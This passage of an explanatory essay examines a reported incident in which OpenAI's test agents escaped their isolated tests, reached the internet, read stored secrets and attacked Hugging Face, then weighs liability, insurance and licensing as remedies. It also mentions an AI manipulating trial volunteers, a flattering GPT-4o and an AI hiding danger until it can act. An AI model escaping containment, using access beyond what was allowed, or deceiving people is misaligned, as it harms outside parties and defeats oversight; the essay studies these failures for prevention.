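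A short pause would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI stopped the agents' access for a while in early July and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but within about a day of resuming the tests, agents had found another way onto the internet. The company would have had to stop for long enough to improve its monitoring or isolate the tests much more thoroughly. This weakens any claim that the on-call staff could have prevented the whole accident by pausing the tests on 27 June, unless their decision had also alerted the company's leaders to the message board.

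OpenAI reports that another possible remedy is to run models with the instructions and software it uses for its public products. In experiments after the incident, this could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A hundredfold drop would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven might have been enough to cause the incident, because METR found that hundreds of agents had used a method devised by one agent.

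### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

The strongest evidence of economic pressure comes from a New York Times investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Months before the break-in, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures.

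This resembles the budget memo in the burst tank example, because people proposed a safeguard and managers put the schedule first. Frenkel and colleagues also describe a wider pattern. Outside security researchers said they had found flaws that exposed OpenAI's internal messages, and that the company had at first disregarded their reports. Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at a security firm, thought OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure".

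However, the emails aren't enough to establish what caused the break-in. The employees are anonymous, and they complained about tests of models that OpenAI wanted to release. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a launch date can't directly explain why OpenAI kept testing it. Pressure to launch other models may still have contributed indirectly, since a company that neglects monitoring to release one model on time will probably monitor its others poorly too.

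David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned that autumn and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that it "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

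Robinson's criticism is only partly economic. As quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" among people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. This is closer to Bob Bea's view that hubris causes disasters than to a theory about profits. Robinson also wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation, and researchers to develop new science before anyone builds much more capable models. There would be little reason to call for new science if companies already knew how to make their models safe and were just unwilling to pay for it.

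In his job, he could easily see how fast OpenAI released models, but he probably learned less about why the on-call staff let a particular test continue.

Some other evidence about OpenAI's priorities comes from after the accident, so it can't explain the accident. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that the team's specialists now reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Putting the specialists closer to the people who build the models could even help, if their warnings then reach someone who can act.

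Comparing OpenAI with its rivals doesn't show which explanation is right either. Google, Meta and Anthropic have had similar incidents, which could reflect a gap in the whole field's engineering knowledge or the competition between all four companies. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, makes the economic case in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, arguing that competition leaves each company little reason to add safety controls on its own. OpenAI has reported more such incidents than the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns on AI safety, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI because of its very bad security and sloppy training. But a company that looks harder for incidents or discloses more of them will also have more on record.

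### Who expected to pay?

Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the attack without knowing where it came from. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue instead asked the company to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity research.

The incident also harmed OpenAI. Its agents broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all work on the research model. The activity staff saw on 27 June was inside OpenAI's own network, so they most likely expected any damage to fall on their own company. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI let the test continue because only others would be harmed.

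### What nobody outside OpenAI knows

OpenAI says it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. Both descriptions are true, but neither explains why people let the tests go on. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel similarly objected to the claim that the AI had "gone rogue", because it blames the model and lets the company avoid saying that it messed up its experiment.

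OpenAI's technical report describes the software and training in detail. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a further review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes none of the employees' reasoning. The outside investigators couldn't supply it because OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Staff had already let the test continue in June, and the tests were starting again by 7 July.

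For now, the evidence best fits an engineering failure that poor communication and haste made worse. No developer knows how to guarantee that agents won't behave this way, but OpenAI saw the first warning about six weeks before the break-in and could have afforded much better monitoring. Haste across the company is well documented, but nobody has yet shown that it influenced the decision on 27 June. The staff on call may have been thinking about a deadline, or may have believed the agents could not get out.

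METR wants independent researchers with access to the models and their training data to investigate the worst future incidents, mainly to find out what drove the models' behaviour and how training produced it. Those answers would help engineers, but investigators would also need staff messages to find out whether schedule pressure contributed. DuPont's reasons for continuing to use C8, for example, came out because lawyers obtained its files. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

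## Would making AI developers pay for harm prevent accidents?

A lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face might reveal OpenAI's internal messages. The threat of a lawsuit might also have made OpenAI more careful beforehand. How much more careful depends on whether accidents are caused more by economic pressure or by engineering failure. A developer that skips a known safeguard because others will bear the harm should add it once it has to pay for that harm. But liability can't make a developer add a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

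Even then, the prospect of paying can change what a developer does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would make $800 million by releasing a new model now, but there is a 10% chance that the model does $10 billion of harm to others, and no known precaution would help. The company will release the model if it won't have to pay for the harm, but if it is liable, it will hold the model back because the expected damages of $1 billion are more than it would make. If a year of research costing $200 million could cut the chance of harm to 2%, a liable company would do the research and then release the model, expecting to gain $400 million after research costs and damages.

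That assumes the model is still worth $800 million after the delay. If rivals had released similar models by then and the company's model was worth only $300 million, the company would do better to drop the project than to pay for the research. Liability therefore encourages more research if it applies to every developer, because then they all have a reason to wait.

### What careful developers don't pay for

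In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law requires too little of AI developers. When a driver hits someone, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a big car. Similarly, a developer that had done all the usual tests would probably not be liable if a criminal got around its model's safeguards and used the model for an enormous scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

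Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI the way they treat blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under this rule, called strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm its system caused even if it had followed best practice. The rule matters most where accidents come from engineering failure, because best practice may not prevent harm when nobody has solved the underlying problem.

One objection is that strict liability would hold back useful technology. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and that society should want developers to slow down at that point. That reply holds only if developers and their customers get most of the benefits. A model that helped cure a disease would benefit millions of people who had never paid for it, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might hold back a model worth releasing.

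### Damages for near misses

Strict liability does little about harm that is too large for the developer to pay for, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

Weil's solution is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would make the company compensate them and pay for the risk it took by using a system that might have deceived people on a far larger scale.

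Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the developer can pay at most $20 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion for each near miss makes the developer pay for the whole risk on average. If there are only 10, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer could pay only 2% of it. Weil accepts that near-miss damages won't work if they are rarely triggered. Near misses may be rarest with the most dangerous systems, since an AI that understood its situation might behave well until it could do serious damage.

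A company that could owe $10 billion for a near miss would also have a strong reason to hide it. And it would have to pay only if somebody sued. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing.

### When do insurers reduce risk?

Compulsory insurance replaces a large, uncertain loss with a yearly premium. It worked well for Texas oil wells, where insurers knew roughly what it cost to plug a well, but insurers know very little about the cost or likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

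*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance could make the leading AI developers safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Insurance by itself makes people less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. It reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and safety research more than make up for this. That is possible only if firms were taking too little care to begin with.

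Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay for harm is probably not the main reason AI developers take too little care. Commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves. Smaller developers may well have been unable to pay it in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a lot since. Trout gives more weight to other reasons and thinks an insurer could help address each one.

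| Why developers take too little care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|
| Preventing rare catastrophes wins few customers in a race for market share | Require minimum precautions from every developer |
| Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results | Fund research that all the developers use |
| One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, but each company would like the others to pay for preventing it | Inspect them all and put pressure on the careless ones |
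| Founders are overconfident and have never experienced a catastrophe | Charge them every year for risks they would rather ignore |

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. This is only a guess, but it fits the model of an AI race in which teams neglect safety even though they would lose everything they hoped to win in a disaster. If Trout is right, making developers able to pay for harm will not be enough to prevent accidents.

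Insurers in other industries work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large clients and a single accident could ruin them. Insurance against rare environmental disasters, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against frequent minor pollution has had little effect or made things worse. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and *mutuals*, which belong to the companies they insure, do best. Insurance works badly when escaping blame is cheaper than preventing harm. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden after a breach. Trout therefore favours clear, strict liability, because it leaves less for lawyers to dispute.

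Based on these findings, Trout rejects a law that would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of general cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the biggest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to buy cover, of at least $2 billion, for named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and would bar them from using their own subsidiaries. Insurers told Trout that they would charge around 6 to 10% of the maximum payout for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and they would probably not offer much more than $500 million. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurers to share the risk.

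The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which AI companies are safer and charge them less. Trout replies that insurers can still refuse to cover companies that lack particular safeguards, much as cyber insurers insist on extra login checks. Trout adds that insurers can charge companies more for operating on a larger scale, which would discourage developers from releasing too much too soon. Charging for scale could help even if nobody knows how to make the systems safe, whereas insurers can only require safeguards that somebody already knows how to build.

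According to Trout, insurers have been fairly good at pricing dangers they anticipated, but the September 11 attacks and the COVID-19 lockdowns caught them unprepared. An AI catastrophe could easily catch them unprepared too.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer can't pay the full cost of a catastrophe it causes, the other leading developers should have to cover the rest. Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion and the company responsible can pay $40 billion. Four equally risky rivals would owe $15 billion each. This would give developers a reason to watch one another and share their safety tools, even while competing for customers. Friedman's simplest version would make the responsible company pay everything it could first, to stop it from relying on its rivals to pay.

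Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from figures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect size, so a company could become much more careful without lowering its share of the damages. Even the whole industry might be unable to pay the damages from a major disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI system could help someone release a worse virus.

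The American nuclear industry offers a rough test of this idea. Since 1975 reactor owners have had to help pay for one another's accidents. Yet, as Trout points out, they set up their institute for inspecting each other's plants only after the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Shared liability alone was apparently not enough to make them do it.

### Did capping liability make nuclear power less safe?

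Reactor owners share the bill for a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear plants. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Together, the insurance and these payments cap the industry's liability at about $16.3 billion. Compensation and cleanup after Fukushima have cost far more. Congress nevertheless extended the system for 40 years in 2024 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

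Critics say the law gives nuclear plant owners too little reason to be careful. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that because owners share the cost of an accident, none of them has to consider the cost of risks specific to its own plant. A company whose reactor melts down owes the shared fund no more per reactor than a company that had no accident.

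Premiums for each site's own insurance do depend partly on safety, but the effect is small. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) report in *Preparing for the Improbable* that these premiums averaged about $800,000 a year, and that a reactor's safety record could lower its premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The difference in premiums between the best and worst records was therefore about $400,000 a year, which is trivial for a nuclear plant.

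Dubin and Rothwell also calculated how long an owner would wait to install a new safety system that cut the chance of an accident by a tenth. The owner has some reason to wait because the system gets cheaper as other plants adopt it.

| Most an owner could owe per reactor after an accident | Reduction for installing the system | Time before the owner installs it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 3.81 years |
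| $65 million | None | 3.58 years |
| $65 million | 30% | 1.65 years |

In a model of how utilities behave, raising the bill thirteenfold made little difference to the delay, but giving safer owners a discount more than halved it. Real utilities may behave differently, but the result suggests that AI developers would respond more to a charge that fell as they became safer than to a larger flat charge, provided that someone could measure their safety.

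Econlib (2016) quotes an argument that the cap on reactor owners' liability may be efficient, because too many people and businesses would settle near reactors if victims received full compensation. That is a reason to limit what victims receive, but not what owners pay, since the government could collect the difference as a fine. A better defence of the cap is that owners would still lose a lot in an accident. Dubin and Rothwell note that Three Mile Island cost its owner more than it cost the public.

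Nobody can tell from the record whether the cap weakened safety, because American commercial reactors have operated under both the cap and strict federal inspection. Weil thinks this combination would work badly for AI. Nuclear regulators know how to make a reactor safe and can require it even when the owner's liability is limited, but no regulator could yet write rules that would make a very powerful AI system safe. A cap on liability would therefore weaken an AI developer's reasons for caution without anything reliable to replace them.

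### Proving who caused the harm

A developer will not have to pay for harm that nobody can trace to it. If a terrorist learned to make a weapon from three chatbots and a textbook, the victims' families could hardly prove which source made the difference. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raises a similar problem with an agent that one business builds on another company's freely available model and runs on a third company's computers. If the agent harmed someone, a court would have to decide how to divide the blame.

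Some harm is even less direct. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes its methods and so helps its rivals catch up. The leading companies might then rush out unsafe products, but the people harmed could not sue the developer that started the rush.

Better records would help in some cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should document the risks they identify and their reasons for accepting them, as makers of aviation software already do. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face break-in does not explain why staff let the tests continue, and such records could fill gaps like this. They could also protect a careful company by showing what it had done.

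Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force in the United States, because a court can find a company negligent even if it followed common industry practice. In 1932, for example, a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio, although most tugs did not, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost.

But a company that expects a court to read its records may write less down, as DuPont's lawyers probably would have done. A documentation rule therefore has to specify what companies must record, and somebody has to check that they do.

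### Approval before release

Regulators can also require a developer to get a licence or pass safety tests before releasing a model. This works even if the developer has no money and the courts no longer function, because the regulator acts before anyone is hurt. Such rules can also put the burden of proof on the developer to show that a model is safe. Weil would consider requiring the kind of approval that drugs need if near misses turned out to be too rare for punitive damages to work.

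It is hard to know what to test. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured flattery. Rules can also go out of date quickly. Friedman points out that a rule for models above a certain size would not cover smaller models that had become just as dangerous.

Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, because it happened during testing, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. A licence would have had to cover the company's internal testing. That seems feasible, since an inspector wouldn't need to know how to make agents honest to check whether they can reach the internet.

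Licensing works best for safeguards that engineers already understand, such as isolating tests. Liability works better where only the developer knows enough to notice a danger, because it gives the developer a reason to look for it. The two can be used together.

### Who has to pay in December 2026?

American law does not make AI developers pay for all the harm their systems cause. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while nobody agrees on which precautions are reasonable. But according to Anat Lior of Drexel University, a court can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

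By August 2026 OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Other plaintiffs have sued health insurers, claiming that the insurers' AI systems wrongly denied coverage for treatment. Congress has done little to settle who pays for such harm. The main federal law specifically about AI, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images published without consent. A Senate bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care when designing features that keep children engaged, but the House left that duty out of its own bill, the KIDS Act.

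State attorneys general could also act under existing laws on consumer protection, privacy or computer crime. Axios reports that more than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in.

The European Union has gone further for consumers. It abandoned a proposed law on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised product liability directive covers software, including AI. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to recover its losses.

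Makers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member countries may limit it. Where the defence applies, a developer that proved an accident came from a gap in that knowledge would owe its victims nothing under the directive.
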